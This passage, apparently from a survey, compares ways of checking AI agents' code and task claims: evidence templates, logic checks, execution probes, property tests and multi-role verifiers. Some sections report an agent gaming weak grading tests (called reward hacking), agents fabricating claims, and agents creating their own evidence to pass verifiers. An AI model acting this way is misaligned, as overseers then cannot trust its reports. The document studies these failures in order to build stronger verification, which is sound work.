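| Java bugs, first guess | Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Java bugs, first five guesses | Opus 4.5 | 43.3% | 47.8% |
| Java bugs, first five guesses | Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1% | 30.0% |

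Sonnet 4.5 gained almost nothing from the template on the code questions. The paper's text gives the model's score without the template as 85.3%, which would make the small gain a small loss. On the Java bugs, the model did worse with the template on all six measures that Ugare and Chandra report, including three that required finding only one of the faulty places. They suggest that the template may help less when a model already does well without it. That could explain the result on the code questions, but not the Java bugs, where Sonnet 4.5 scored lower than Opus 4.5 without the template.

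The samples are also small. With 15 questions, one answer going from no credit to full credit changes the average by 6.7 points, and Opus 4.5's gain on the code questions was 8.7 points. Its gain in the last rows of the table amounts to four bugs.

A bug in Mockito, a Java testing library, shows how the template can help. The program crashed because a function called itself endlessly. Without the template, Opus 4.5 blamed that function, but with the template it traced the steps that led there and found an earlier line that had replaced a safe table entry with one that pointed to itself. It listed that code first, which is where the official fix was made.

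### The template without a reference patch

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Interpretation*, tested the template without an official fix. The agent saw one patch, the tests and the repository, and had to predict, without running anything, whether the patch would pass. Half of the patches were wrong.

Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, got 69.5% of 128 patches from one benchmark right without the template and 68.8% with it. On 200 patches from a harder benchmark, the figures were 65.5% and 69.0%. The template raised the accuracy of three open-weight models by at most one percentage point and sometimes lowered it.

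These results are much worse than the 93.0% with an official fix. This may be partly because the agent had no working patch to compare against and had to work out the correct behaviour itself. But the patches also came from newer and harder benchmarks, so the two studies don't show how much the official fix helped.

He and colleagues ran the template only once in each setting, and they were promoting their own method. In that method, a program accepts a verdict only after the agent has submitted the required evidence. The method did better than the template, but with Opus 4.8 it reached only about 71% on both benchmarks.

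### Errors that remain

Ugare and Chandra's error analysis shows that an agent with the template can still skip cases or make unsupported claims, although they say it cannot. They found three main kinds of mistake among those Opus 4.5 still made on the 200 patches.

The template required the agent to follow the code all the way through, but in some cases the agent just assumed what a function does. In other cases, the function came from an outside library whose source wasn't available, and the agent guessed what it does from its name. Searching the library's documentation might help in those cases, as long as the documentation covers the right version.

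The third kind is harder to fix with more evidence. The agent found a real difference between the patches but wrongly concluded that it wouldn't affect the tests. A verifier that only compared each factual claim with the code would mark every claim as supported, because the mistake was in the inference from the facts.

An agent can also collect good evidence and still stop too early. One RubberDuckBench question is about whether a program needs a certain check for a missing build folder. With the template, Opus 4.5 traced five functions, correctly found a situation in which the folder's name could be empty, and confidently concluded that the check was necessary. But the check is redundant, because in that situation a later step looks for a file in the folder, finds none and stops with an error. The answer scored 57%.

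Every function in that answer's table could have a correct file and line number, and the claim "this check is necessary" could still be false. It is a negative claim, because it means that nothing else in the program does the same job. To verify it, the agent would have had to follow the empty name forward through the program as well as back to its source.

The model also struggles to find faults outside the code that a test calls directly. In one Java bug, the test calls a class that reads tables from text files, but the fault is in another class that holds the settings. The model repeatedly overlooked that class.

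### How well models can trace a large program

Tracing code by reading it is difficult even for recent models. *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-FLUX, a benchmark of 480 questions about what happens when tests run in 12 large Python projects. The researchers got the correct answers by running the tests and recording each step. The models could read the test and any file in the project, but couldn't run code.

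GPT-5.4, the best of the five models, answered 37.7% correctly. The table shows its results on some of the questions about a single test.

| What the question asks about | Questions | GPT-5.4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which lines run inside one function | 23 | 70% |
| Which errors occur and how the program handles them | 28 | 64% |
| What values variables have at a given point | 106 | 48% |
| How the program moves between functions | 78 | 26% |
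| Which assignment supplies each value that the program uses | 59 | 7% |

The scoring is strict, since one wrong item in a long list makes the whole answer wrong. But when the researchers read all 299 of GPT-5.4's incorrect answers, they classed only 7% as formatting problems or near misses. In one case, the question asked for the links between assignments and uses inside one function. There were 44, but the model listed 260 because it included links from functions that the question had excluded.

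These questions are harder than many that a verifier faces, because judging whether a particular value comes from line 12 is easier than listing every such link. The median question involved 603 function calls, and the models could make at most 25 tool calls to read the code. The test did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Sol, which may do much better.

Better search alone wouldn't solve the problem. In *RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models had to predict the result of an expression in a test. Even with exactly the files it needed, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, was right only 69.1% of the time. All the models in that study are old now.

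When the same models had to identify the files a test uses, most of the files they named were correct, but they missed many. GPT-5.4 also tended to stop early on SWE-FLUX when Python ran a function that the code didn't visibly call. Call graphs miss some of the same hidden calls, so if a model and a call graph both find no caller for a function, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent checks.

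## Checking claims with program analysis and execution

Some claims about code can be checked by analyzing the code with a program or running it, so a verifier needn't rely on a model's reading of it. For example, a Java compiler checks that a local variable gets a value on every path that leads to its use, and rejects the code if it doesn't. A verifier can also run a function to find out what it returns for a particular input.

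Program analysis examines code without running it. It can cover every possible input, but the tools usually have to approximate, so they may raise false alarms. Execution gives exact results, but only for the cases that run.

Program analysis and execution add little when a program is short enough for a model to trace correctly. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, had the model deepseek-chat predict the output of small Python programs and checked 1,257 claims in its reasoning. All 337 claims about the programs' structure were true. The only errors were in claims about values from particular runs, such as loop counts, where 3.0% were wrong on one benchmark and 0.4% on the other. Analysis and execution can add more on large projects like those in SWE-FLUX, where GPT-5.4 got fewer than half of the questions about variable values right.

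### Turning an explanation into logic

Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, propose a way to check a model's explanation of code with formal logic. The full method has four steps:

1. A model searches the code, answers a question about it and explains the answer in prose.
2. A model translates the explanation into predicates, which are short formal statements such as "`x` has no value at line 12".
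3. An analysis tool computes facts from the code and confirms that the predicates are true.
4. Soufflé, a tool that applies logical rules, checks whether the predicates satisfy a condition that must hold for the answer to stand.

The code must therefore imply the claims, and the claims must imply the condition. Sistla and colleagues built and tested everything except the third step, which they leave to future work.

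Here is a small program, adapted from one of their examples:

```
1  int start = 0;
2  int limit = 7;
3  output(limit);
4  int total = start;
5  output(total);
```

Suppose a model answers that `output` only ever receives 0. The translation of its explanation should contain these predicates, where the last number is the line:

```
defZero("start", 1)
defNonZero("limit", 2)
outputFn("limit", 3)
copy("total", "start", 4)
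outputFn("total", 5)
```

Under one rule, a copy of a zero variable is also zero. Under another, the program is unsafe if a variable that goes into `output` received a nonzero value on an earlier line. Soufflé finds that `total` is zero, so line 5 is fine. But `limit` is nonzero from line 2 and goes into `output` on line 3, so the program is unsafe and the model's answer is wrong.

Suppose the translation contains `defZero("limit", 2)` instead, or leaves out line 2. Soufflé finds nothing unsafe, and the wrong answer goes undetected because the logic, though correct, is applied to a different program. The missing third step would catch a false predicate by comparing it with the code. Tools for this exist. For example, *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) computes facts for Soufflé from the intermediate code that a compiler produces.

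### Results on 40 questions

Sistla and colleagues first tested the method on 20 bugs from Google's internal projects in which a program read a variable before giving it a value. A monitoring tool had already caught each bug while the program was running, so the model only had to explain the cause. The condition was that an expression has no value at one place in the program and that this missing value flows to a second place, where the program uses it.

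Gemini 2.0 Flash explained each of 20 bugs five times, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. With one translation per explanation, Soufflé confirmed 18 of the 88. The translations often left out predicates even when the prose contained the relevant claim. Combining the predicates from five translations raised the number confirmed to 36, covering 13 of the bugs. With the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro, Soufflé confirmed 27 using a single translation.

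The method confirmed none of the 12 invalid explanations, which is encouraging, but with so few cases the true error rate could be as high as about 22%. Combining the five translations is also risky because one false predicate from any of them could complete a chain that doesn't exist in the code, although Sistla and colleagues argue that combining them only adds missing facts.

In the second test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to judge whether two versions of a piece of code were equivalent. Equivalence required every relevant variable to end with an equivalent value in both versions. The model answered 12 of the 20 questions correctly. The logical check accepted 9 of those correct answers and rejected 3, and it rejected 6 of the 8 wrong answers.

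In all six, the model had wrongly answered that the versions were equivalent. One version called `has_value()` and the other called `IsEmpty()`, and the model's reasoning treated them as opposites based on their names. The check treats functions with different names as different, so it rejected the answer without any information about what either function does. It rejected the three correct answers because of the same conservative approach. In one, a programmer had replaced a `switch` statement with an equivalent series of `if` statements, and the predicates couldn't express that equivalence.

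A checker that always returned "not equivalent" would have caught the same 6 errors and missed the same 2, but it would have rejected 6 correct answers instead of 3. On this sample, then, the benefit of the logic was confirming three pairs of equivalent programs. Sistla and colleagues had also chosen 15 of the 20 questions because the predicates were sufficient for them.

The user has to write the condition, which is fairly easy for a memory error but much harder for a question like "Does any caller depend on the order of this list?" In the equivalence test, the model also listed which variables to compare and which ones correspond between the versions. If it left out a variable that differed, the check could confirm a false answer.

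### Proving that an error cannot happen

The program under analysis can also be wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with EVIDENT, a system that checks warnings about Android drivers, the code that controls a phone's hardware. Dismissing a warning means claiming that no possible run triggers the error. Frama-C/Eva, an analysis tool for C, can prove such claims, but analyzing a whole driver precisely takes too long. EVIDENT therefore has a model write a small program that sets up only the relevant code, and Eva determines whether the warning can be dismissed.

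One audio driver checks that a number is at most 16 and then uses it to limit a loop that writes to a 16-item list. The number has 64 bits, but the program cuts it to 32 after the check. The value −(2³² − 17) therefore passes the check and becomes 17, so the loop writes past the end of the list. A model could easily set up the analysis with inputs from 0 to 16, and Eva would then correctly prove that the program is safe for those inputs. EVIDENT prevents this by making numeric inputs cover the full range of their type. It also checks that the analysis can reach the suspicious line without skipping earlier steps.

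The test used 200 warnings, of which 40 were real bugs and 160 were false alarms. With GPT-5.5 writing the setup, EVIDENT dismissed 102 false alarms and no real bugs. With three other models, it also dismissed no real bugs, but it dismissed fewer false alarms. Several alternative systems let GPT-5.5 make the final decision itself. Their overall accuracy was 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points higher, but they dismissed 11 to 18 of the 40 real bugs. The developers had debugged EVIDENT's checks on the same 200 warnings, although with setups written by a different model. Each case cost about $0.50 in model fees and took about 10 minutes.

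Letting the tool decide also avoids the risk that a model trusts the tool's output too readily. In their main study, Liu and Gao gave models invented analysis notes about C and C++ functions. When the notes falsely reported a safety check, deepseek-chat detected 11 percentage points fewer of the real vulnerabilities, and four of seven other models detected 13 to 19 points fewer. Notes that falsely reported a missing check never significantly reduced accuracy, apparently because the models looked for the check and found it.

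### Findings that a program must reproduce

Agentic Interpretation, the method by He and colleagues that did slightly better than the evidence template on patches, can also require a run as evidence. A control program runs the model's tool calls and keeps a record of its findings according to two rules:

- **Step**: the model proposes an entry, such as a claim with a file and line number. The control program adds it only if it passes fixed checks, and never deletes an entry.
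- **Close**: the model proposes a final answer. The control program accepts it only if the record contains everything that this answer requires and nothing that contradicts it.

The control program also grades the evidence for each item. An item is "open" if it has no evidence, "filled" if it has only the model's text, "cited" if the text refers to a line that exists, and "witnessed" if the control program ran code and observed the result itself. An item doesn't count as "witnessed" just because the model writes "I reproduced the crash".

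He and colleagues tested part of the method without execution. On one patch benchmark, the open-weight model GLM-5 had an F1 of 0.256 for detecting bad patches on its own and 0.543 with the full method. A separate comparison suggests which parts helped. F1 was 0.268 with the evidence template alone, 0.301 with the permanent record added, and 0.383 when a basic version of the new requirements replaced the template. When GLM-5 had to locate bugs, the permanent record accounted for most of the drop in irrelevant lines in the model's first five guesses. It reduced them from 71.0 to 19.8, and the new requirements reduced them slightly further, to 17.2.

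The tests with execution used warnings that two analysis tools gave for 30 Java projects. Some warnings were about null dereferences, where a program tries to use an object that isn't there and crashes, and others were about resource leaks, where it opens something like a file and never closes it. GLM-5 had to write a small program that triggered the fault. A crash counted only if it started at the flagged line in the project's code, and a leak counted only if a file opened at that line was still open at the end.

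| | Agentic Interpretation | Same model with an ordinary command line |
|---|---|---|
| Null dereferences reproduced, out of 475 | 293 (61.7%) | 253 (53.3%) |
| Resource leaks reproduced, out of 117 | 62 (53.0%) | 58 (49.6%) |
| Program runs per warning | 15.9 | 24.5 |
| Cost per warning | $3.66 | $8.83 |

He and colleagues ran each method only once here, so the small difference on leaks may be chance.

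They also used 142 pairs of short programs, each with a faulty and a corrected version. The control program confirmed the fault in all 142 faulty versions and in none of the corrected ones. GLM-5 had submitted attempts for 138 of the corrected versions, and the control program rejected them all. Two fake crash reports that the researchers wrote by hand would have passed the crash check, but GLM-5 never produced one.

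A reproduced crash proves that the fault can happen, but the model's test program may call a function in a way that the project's own code never does. If the model fails to reproduce a fault, the warning stays unresolved.

### Writing a probe for a claim

A verifier can use the same idea for ordinary claims by writing a probe, a short script or test whose result depends on whether the claim is true. Take the false claim that Python's `sorted()` rearranges the original list:

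```
xs = [2, 1]
sorted(xs)
print(xs)
```

If the claim were true, this would print `[1, 2]`. It prints `[2, 1]`, so the claim is false.

Checking the claim that `find_user()` returns `None` for a missing user takes more preparation, because the verifier needs a test database and a name that isn't in it. If the script stops because the database isn't running, the result is not evidence for or against the claim.

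*Second-Order Problem Solving for Recursive Self-Improvement in Formal Verification* (2026) describes a useful procedure for testing hypotheses with scripts. Before running a script, a model writes down the hypothesis, the inputs, what must stay the same and the result it predicts. If the script itself fails, the system records a technical problem and doesn't count it against the hypothesis. Otherwise, the verdict is "contradicted", "inconclusive" or "supported under tested conditions".

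### What a run proves

A general claim, such as "this function never returns a negative number", covers every valid input. One valid input that gives −1 refutes it, but a thousand correct results support it only for the inputs tested. For a claim that something can happen, such as "this function can crash", one crash is proof, but a thousand runs without a crash don't refute it.

Passing tests can miss a fault for two reasons. They may never run the faulty code, as with a Django patch in *Probe to Generate* (2026). It passed every test because the tests checked only the output of the function `escape()`, and none ran the code for web addresses that also needed to change. Or they may run the right code on the wrong inputs. If a share *p* of inputs triggers a fault, the chance that *n* independent random inputs include at least one of them is

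1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 100 inputs, this is 63% if one input in 100 triggers the fault, but only 10% if one in 1,000 does.

### Property tests

A property test generates many inputs and checks that a general statement holds for each. Formally, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, describe such a test as an approximation of

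∀*x* : *pre*(*x*) ⇒ *P*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

For every input *x* that meets the program's requirements *pre*, the input and the output *f*(*x*) must satisfy the property *P*. The test's author has to choose the inputs, the requirements and the property well. For example, a test that only checks whether a sorting function's output is in order would pass a function that drops half the list and sorts the rest.

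One test in the study checks cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule. According to its manual, `*/2` in the weekday field means every second day starting on Sunday, so a job with that setting should never run on a Monday. The test generated schedules, compared cronie's list of run times with the times the manual implies, and found a case where cronie listed midnight on a Monday. The agent had written its own 92-line model of the manual to calculate the expected times, and a mistake in that model would have produced a false alarm.

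False alarms are common. Naziri and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to test ten large programs, then examined a random 30 of the 627 distinct failures and found that only 9 were real faults. They filed 180 bug reports in total, 44 of which duplicated other people's reports. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the other 136 and rejected 3, and most of the rest await an answer.

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) ran an earlier version of this experiment on 100 Python packages. Their agent reviewed its own test failures and reported only those it considered real, at $5.56 per report. A model then removed the lowest-scoring fifth of the reports, and people judged 56% of a sample of the rest to be valid bugs.

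Some false alarms came from misunderstanding what the programmers intended. The agent tested whether `easter()` in the library *python-dateutil* always returns a Sunday, and found years in which it didn't. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can also use the older Julian calendar. The test disproved the property the agent was checking, but it didn't show that the function was broken.

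### Differential tests

A differential test runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results. It would have quickly settled the Django `format()` case, since the two patches behave differently for the year 476. In *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, Osmani (2026) recommends these tests for moving a system to new code that should behave the same way. The tester should ignore irrelevant differences such as spacing and keep a list of intended changes.

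A difference in behaviour between two versions proves that they aren't equivalent, but not which one is wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) discusses an audit of 877 patches that had passed their benchmark's tests. Running all of the projects' own tests exposed 68 as wrong. Differential tests found 260 that behaved differently from the official fix, including 215 that the projects' tests had missed. People examined 77 of the 260 and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. In some cases the official fix may have introduced a behaviour that nobody asked for.

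### Building the environment

To run any of these tests, a verifier needs a working copy of the project with the right libraries, settings and services. Setting this up can take more resources than any other part of the check. In *EnvAgent* (2026), a multi-agent system built working environments for 36 to 49 of 54 repositories, depending on the model, while other agents built them for 20 to 28. Compiling the software often took longer than the model's work. *Speculative Forking* (2026) reduced average setup time by 22% to 42% by trying several approaches in parallel, and succeeded more often.

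Analysis tools need setting up too. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) tested whether agents could get such tools working on real C, C++ and Java projects. The best agent, a new one, succeeded in 33 of 35 tasks (94%), while the best existing agent succeeded in 77%. The agents consistently overestimated their success. A verifier should therefore run one test that ought to pass and one that ought to fail before trusting a new environment.

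Once the environment works, the verifier can reuse it for many claims, so each claim takes much less work on average when the verifier reviews a project regularly than when it answers a single question about an unfamiliar one.

### Choosing between reading, analysis and execution

| | Reading the code | Program analysis | Running the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims covered | Almost any claim about the code | Claims that fit a formal rule, such as "this variable always has a value" | Behaviour that a test can trigger and observe |
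| Strength of the verdict | A model's judgment, with lines that a person can check | Can cover every input if the tool overlooks no possible behaviour and analyzes the right program | Certain for the cases run. One counterexample refutes a general claim |
| Setup cost | Low: a copy of the repository | Medium to high: a suitable tool, often a build, and a formal condition | Often high: a working build with its libraries, data and services |
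| Typical error | Assuming what a function does without checking | A false alarm, or a correct proof about a misstated program | A test that checks the wrong thing or misses the failing case |

A verifier can often decide what to run by reading the code. In the RubberDuckBench question about a missing build folder, for example, a verifier could remove the check and run the program with an empty folder name. The program would still stop with an error, which would refute Opus 4.5's reason for keeping the check. Finding out whether the check matters in some other case would take more runs or an analysis of every execution path.

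## Checking the evidence that a verifier cites

A verifier makes claims of its own, for example that line 340 of a file defines a certain function or that a manual forbids a certain call. Even with full access to a project, the verifier can look in the wrong place, misquote a source or conclude more than the source supports.

An audit described in *Veritas* suggests that wrong conclusions are much more common than invented sources. A model read the programs that grade 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents, and reported 723 suspected defects. Of these, 715 cited code that exists, so checking only for that would have removed 8 reports. A second model, which saw only the reported defect and the source code, then tried to refute each report, and 158 survived. Any doubt counted as a refutation, so some of the rejected reports may have been right. But 83% of the rejections were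 for treating intended behaviour as a defect or exaggerating how serious a defect was, while 4% were for misreading the code or inventing numbers.

### Separating the investigator from the checker

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents Sauron, a verifier in which one model call looks for evidence and another checks it. Researchers at Scale AI and the University of Arizona designed it to grade long agent tasks against a list of criteria. Sauron can read the agent's trace and the final state, meaning the files and data the agent left behind.

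In their main example, a user asks a personal assistant, "Track my February spending and update my house-fund report." The agent's trace has 51 events, but its reply says only that it has updated the report. Three of the 30 criteria for this task need different evidence:

- The stored savings goal is $20,000. Sauron can check this in the final state.
- The Amazon total in the report matches the account data. This requires comparing the saved report with data that the agent retrieved, which is in the trace.
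- The agent looked up the Chase bank account before reporting the total. Only the trace shows the order of events.

Sauron handles each criterion in three stages. An investigator searches the state and the trace with queries that return limited text. When it finds something relevant, it submits a claim with the type and location of the evidence. For the savings goal, the claim is that the goal is $20,000, the type is a stored value and the location is `budget.house_fund.goal`.

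An evidence verifier then independently fetches the content at that location. A program checks exact claims, such as a stored value or the order of two events. Other claims need interpretation, such as the claim that the report attributes the overspending to one-off Amazon purchases. For these, a separate model call is given only the claim and the cited passage, and decides whether the passage fully supports the claim. It isn't given the investigator's reasoning, so a persuasive argument for a wrong conclusion can't influence it.

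Sauron rejects a claim if it can't retrieve the source. In the example, this happens to the claim that the agent emailed the report. The investigator receives the reason and can submit a corrected claim.

Finally, the investigator proposes a verdict of "met" or "unmet", and a finalizer accepts it only if the verified claims support it. The saved report gives the Amazon total as $1,147, while the account data gives $1,832.48, so the criterion is unmet. Sauron has no "unresolved" verdict, so if the investigator reaches its search limits without an answer, Sauron marks the criterion as unmet and notes that evidence was missing.

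### How well Sauron works

Sanayei and colleagues first tested Sauron on 2,586 criteria from 100 personal-assistant episodes, in which the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Two people labelled every criterion, and a senior annotator settled the 5% on which they disagreed. The table compares Sauron with four existing verifiers, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol. F1 measures how well each verifier found the unmet criteria, which made up about 30% of the total.

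| Verifier | What it could inspect | F1 | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Final state and trace | 0.96 | $2.98 |
| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 | $3.88 |
| Archipelago | Changes to the state | 0.92 | $20.58 |
| Autorubric | The agent's response only | 0.65 | $0.76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final state and trace | 0.52 | $2.35 |

Sauron's verdicts differed from the final labels on 65 criteria and Gandalf's on 121. Agent-as-a-Judge, which was designed for code-generation tasks, did worst even though it had access to the same two sources as Sauron.

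The second test used 637 pairs of recorded episodes. One episode in each pair contained an artificial fault, such as a deleted tool call or a claim about something the agent never did, and the other was a control without it. Sauron gave the right verdict on 97% of the faulty episodes and a wrong one on 2% of the controls. When Gandalf also received the full trace, it detected 74% of the faults, with 7% false alarms. Sauron did worst on faults that changed the order of events.

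Both test sets come from Scale AI's own collection of 700 episodes. The researchers used 50 other episodes from the collection to choose Sauron's evidence types and search limits, and did not change the design once testing began. The other verifiers ran mostly with their default settings, so Sauron may have been better adapted to this kind of task.

TRAIL, a benchmark from another group, contains 148 traces in which annotators marked 841 real errors. Only 31 of the traces come from software tasks. On those, Sauron found 43% of the marked locations, compared with 24% for Gandalf and 21% for the benchmark's own judge. It found both the right location and the right type of error for only 10%, compared with 6% for Gandalf and 4% for the judge. Citing extra locations doesn't lower a verifier's score on these measures. Sauron cost about twice as much as the others on TRAIL, since ruling out a type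 of error can require searching the whole trace.

### What the separate check adds

Sanayei and colleagues also tested Sauron with parts removed, using GPT-5.6 Sol on 860 criteria. Removing access to the trace lowered F1 by 0.15. Removing all checks of whether the cited sources supported the claims lowered it by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%.

With a strong model, finding the right evidence mattered much more than having a separate call check it. But the version without these checks still rejected claims whose sources it couldn't retrieve, and the finalizer still compared the claims with the verdict. The experiment therefore doesn't measure what those two safeguards contribute. Separate checks may help more when a weaker model investigates.

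Sending exact claims to the model instead of the program did not change F1. A mechanical check can still be useful where accepting a false claim would do serious harm. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) compares two ways of tracing numbers in AI-written papers back to recorded results. On its own, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 102 claims, of which 91 were traceable. When a matching program also had to accept the claim, 51 of the 52 accepted claims were traceable. But the combination missed nearly half of the traceable claims, while the model alone missed 3%.

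Matching a claim's words and numbers to its source doesn't always show whether the source supports the claim. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) gives the example of a claim that an account exceeded a limit. The source may contain the same account and numbers but show that the account was below the limit.

Of the 65 remaining disagreements between Sauron and the human labels, 62 came from different interpretations of the criterion and had little to do with the quality of Sauron's evidence. For example, one criterion required the next billing date to be May 22, 2026, but the report said only "May 22". Sauron marked this as unmet because the year was missing, while the annotators accepted it. Another criterion required the report to state debt payments of $2,040. Sauron accepted separate payments of $1,470 and $570, but the annotators did not.

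### Evidence that others can check

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, divide the work further. Their system, from Imperial College London and Microsoft Research, has six roles, each performed by separate model calls:

1. The extractor lists the claims in the agent's run and which claims depend on which, before any checks take place.
2. The compiler decides what the system must check to establish each claim.
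3. The critic looks for a case in which every check would pass although the claim is false, or one would fail although it is true.
4. The oracle proposes a procedure for each check, such as a test or a calculation.
5. The executor carries it out.
6. The judger reviews whether the result really settles the question, and can order a repeat.

An ordinary program coordinates the roles and calculates the verdict from the reviewed results, so no model can set the verdict directly. The compiler, which defines what the finished work must achieve, receives only the task and a description of the environment as it was before the agent started. This prevents the agent's account of its work from replacing the goal with an easier one, such as passing the tests that came with the task.

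The output is a certificate containing the claims, the checks, the evidence and a verdict. A developer can use it to repeat a check that looks doubtful, which is impossible with a single score like VERA's. The certificate doesn't prove that the work is correct, because models still interpret the task, choose the checks and review the results.

The system also distinguishes between evidence from the record (what the agent's tool calls returned) and evidence about the "world" (the files and programs the agent delivered). The record can't settle a check that needs evidence about the delivered work. If only the record supports the final outcome, the verdict is "unverified".

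Sun and colleagues tested the system on 445 recorded runs from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark with 89 command-line tasks. The system ranked the five runs for each task. On 53 tasks, either all the runs had passed the official tests or all had failed, so the ranking made no difference. On the other 36, the system put a successful run first 30 times. An existing method that scores transcripts did so 24 times with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

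The advantage is only around two tasks over the best published result, which was about 28 out of 36 with a different model. A tie for first place also counted as a success if any of the tied runs had passed, which favours a system that sorts runs into a few levels over one that gives precise scores. Certifying a run took tens of minutes, compared with about three minutes to produce it.

### An accepted solution that broke the requirement

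One certificate revealed a fault that the official tests had missed. The task was to find the largest eigenvalue of a matrix and a matching eigenvector, faster than a reference program. A matrix *A* turns one vector into another. If *v* is an eigenvector, the result is just *v* multiplied by a number, the eigenvalue *λ*:

*A v* = *λ v*

The task required the two computed sides to be nearly equal. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the agent's program calculated the eigenvector as (*b*, *λ* − *a*). This formula is correct in exact arithmetic when *b* isn't zero, but computers round numbers.

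After trying 4,083 arrays, the executor found a counterexample in which *a* is about −5.4 × 10²³ and *c* is −0.53. The exact eigenvalue differs from *a* by less than 1, but at this size, neighbouring numbers that the computer can represent are about 67 million apart. The computed *λ* was therefore identical to *a*, so *λ* − *a* was 0. After scaling, the program returned the vector (−1, 0). The second entry of *A v* is then 0.53, but that of *λ v* is 0, so the solution breaks the requirement. A different formula for the eigenvector works on the same matrix.

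The official correctness tests used only one ordinary random matrix of each size. The speed test generated 100 more of each size but didn't check the answers, so the solution got full marks.

Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. The trace gives some evidence for this, because the agent's code failed the agent's own stress test on a 2 × 2 matrix and the agent kept the code anyway. But the agent was also trying to make the code fast, as instructed, and few users have matrices with entries near 10²³. Whatever the agent's reason, anyone can run the counterexample and see that the solution doesn't meet the written requirement.

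### When the verifier is the same model as the author

A model that checks its own work might repeat its mistakes. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *VERIHARNESS* that the model can still find errors if it has different information and a narrower task. In their system, one model attempts a task ten times, then compares the attempts and checks individual claims against the source files. It can recalculate figures and follow written instructions, called skills, about common mistakes.

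A resolver investigates claims that the attempts disagree on, while a challenger tries to refute claims that they all agree on. Suppose the task asks for a company's revenue in 2025. Two attempts take 100 million from a draft report, and a third takes 120 million from the final version. The resolver can settle this by checking which report is newer. If all three attempts give the amount in dollars but the source gives it in euros, only the challenger looks for the error, because the attempts agree on the currency.

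Agreement between attempts was weak evidence that a claim was correct. The researchers analysed ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at each of a set of banking, law and consulting tasks. Of the 917 claims on which all ten attempts agreed, 34% were wrong. The attempts evidently shared many mistakes, just as DeepSeek-R1 and SocREVAL's judge shared one in the "silenced arguments" case.

The attempts disagreed on another 775 claims. At least one attempt was right for 74% of these, but the most common answer was right for only 47%. A verifier that can look up the facts could therefore be right more often than a majority vote.

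The table shows average scores on five benchmarks, mostly of office work, after the verifier chose and revised one of the attempts. The ordinary agent had the same files and tools as VeriHarness, but no skills and no separate resolver and challenger.

| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A single attempt, on average | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Checked and revised by an ordinary agent | 50.7 | 53.1 |
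| VeriHarness without skills | 51.3 | 53.8 |
| Full VeriHarness | 53.4 | 56.1 |

These results support the argument that a model can find its own errors. Zhang and colleagues also say that any gain comes from the model's own attempts and the environment, but that isn't quite right, because people wrote the skills used in this test. Most of VeriHarness's advantage came from the human knowledge in those skills about where to look for errors. Without the skills, it was only 0.6 to 0.7 points better than the ordinary agent.

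Mistakes shared across attempts remain the weak point. On the banking, law and consulting tasks, the challenger never refuted a shared claim that was right in every attempt, but it also confirmed some shared errors. It tended to stop checking where the original attempts had stopped. In about 70% of the cases where it confirmed a shared error, it had checked a correct intermediate result and missed an error in a later step.

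### Evidence that the agent could have written

The agent under review may have produced some of the evidence itself. Verifiers written by Veritas must give the final state priority over the agent's account. If comparing the state before and after the run can settle a requirement, nothing in the conversation can override that result.

In one of its tests, a simulated bank customer asked about a fee rebate, and the agent had to verify the customer's identity before helping. Two runs were nearly identical, but one lacked the tool call that records the identity check in the database. A verifier written without the rule accepted both, because the agent had asked for personal details and the customer had given a date of birth. The verifier that Veritas wrote rejected the run without the database record, as the official grader did.

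The rule is part of a set of instructions about which evidence the verifier will see. Removing the whole set reduced agreement with the official verdicts from 0.787 to 0.726, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Repeated runs of another system on the same benchmark differed by up to 0.083, so the drop may be random variation.

The database isn't independent evidence either, because the agent's own tool call created the record. An agent that recorded an identity check without asking the customer anything would have passed this part of the verifier. For software, it helps to ask what the agent could have changed before the verifier read the evidence.

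| Evidence | What the agent could have changed | A stronger check |
|---|---|---|
| A closing message that says "all tests pass" | The whole message | Read the output of the test run |
| Test output in the trace | The tests, their settings or the program that runs them | Run the original tests on the patch in a clean environment |
| Files and data at the end of the run | Anything it had permission to edit | Recalculate the result from the original data, and find the step that produced it |
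| The repository and task description from before the run | Nothing, if the verifier has its own copy | |

A verifier can easily mistake an agent's own code comment for independent evidence. If the agent adds the comment "this function is safe to call from several threads", the verifier can later quote it accurately from the source file. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their verifier the original repository without the agent's edits. Sauron reads text that the agent wrote, and Sanayei and colleagues warn that such text can mislead its model-based checks. They did not test Sauron against agents trained to exploit it.

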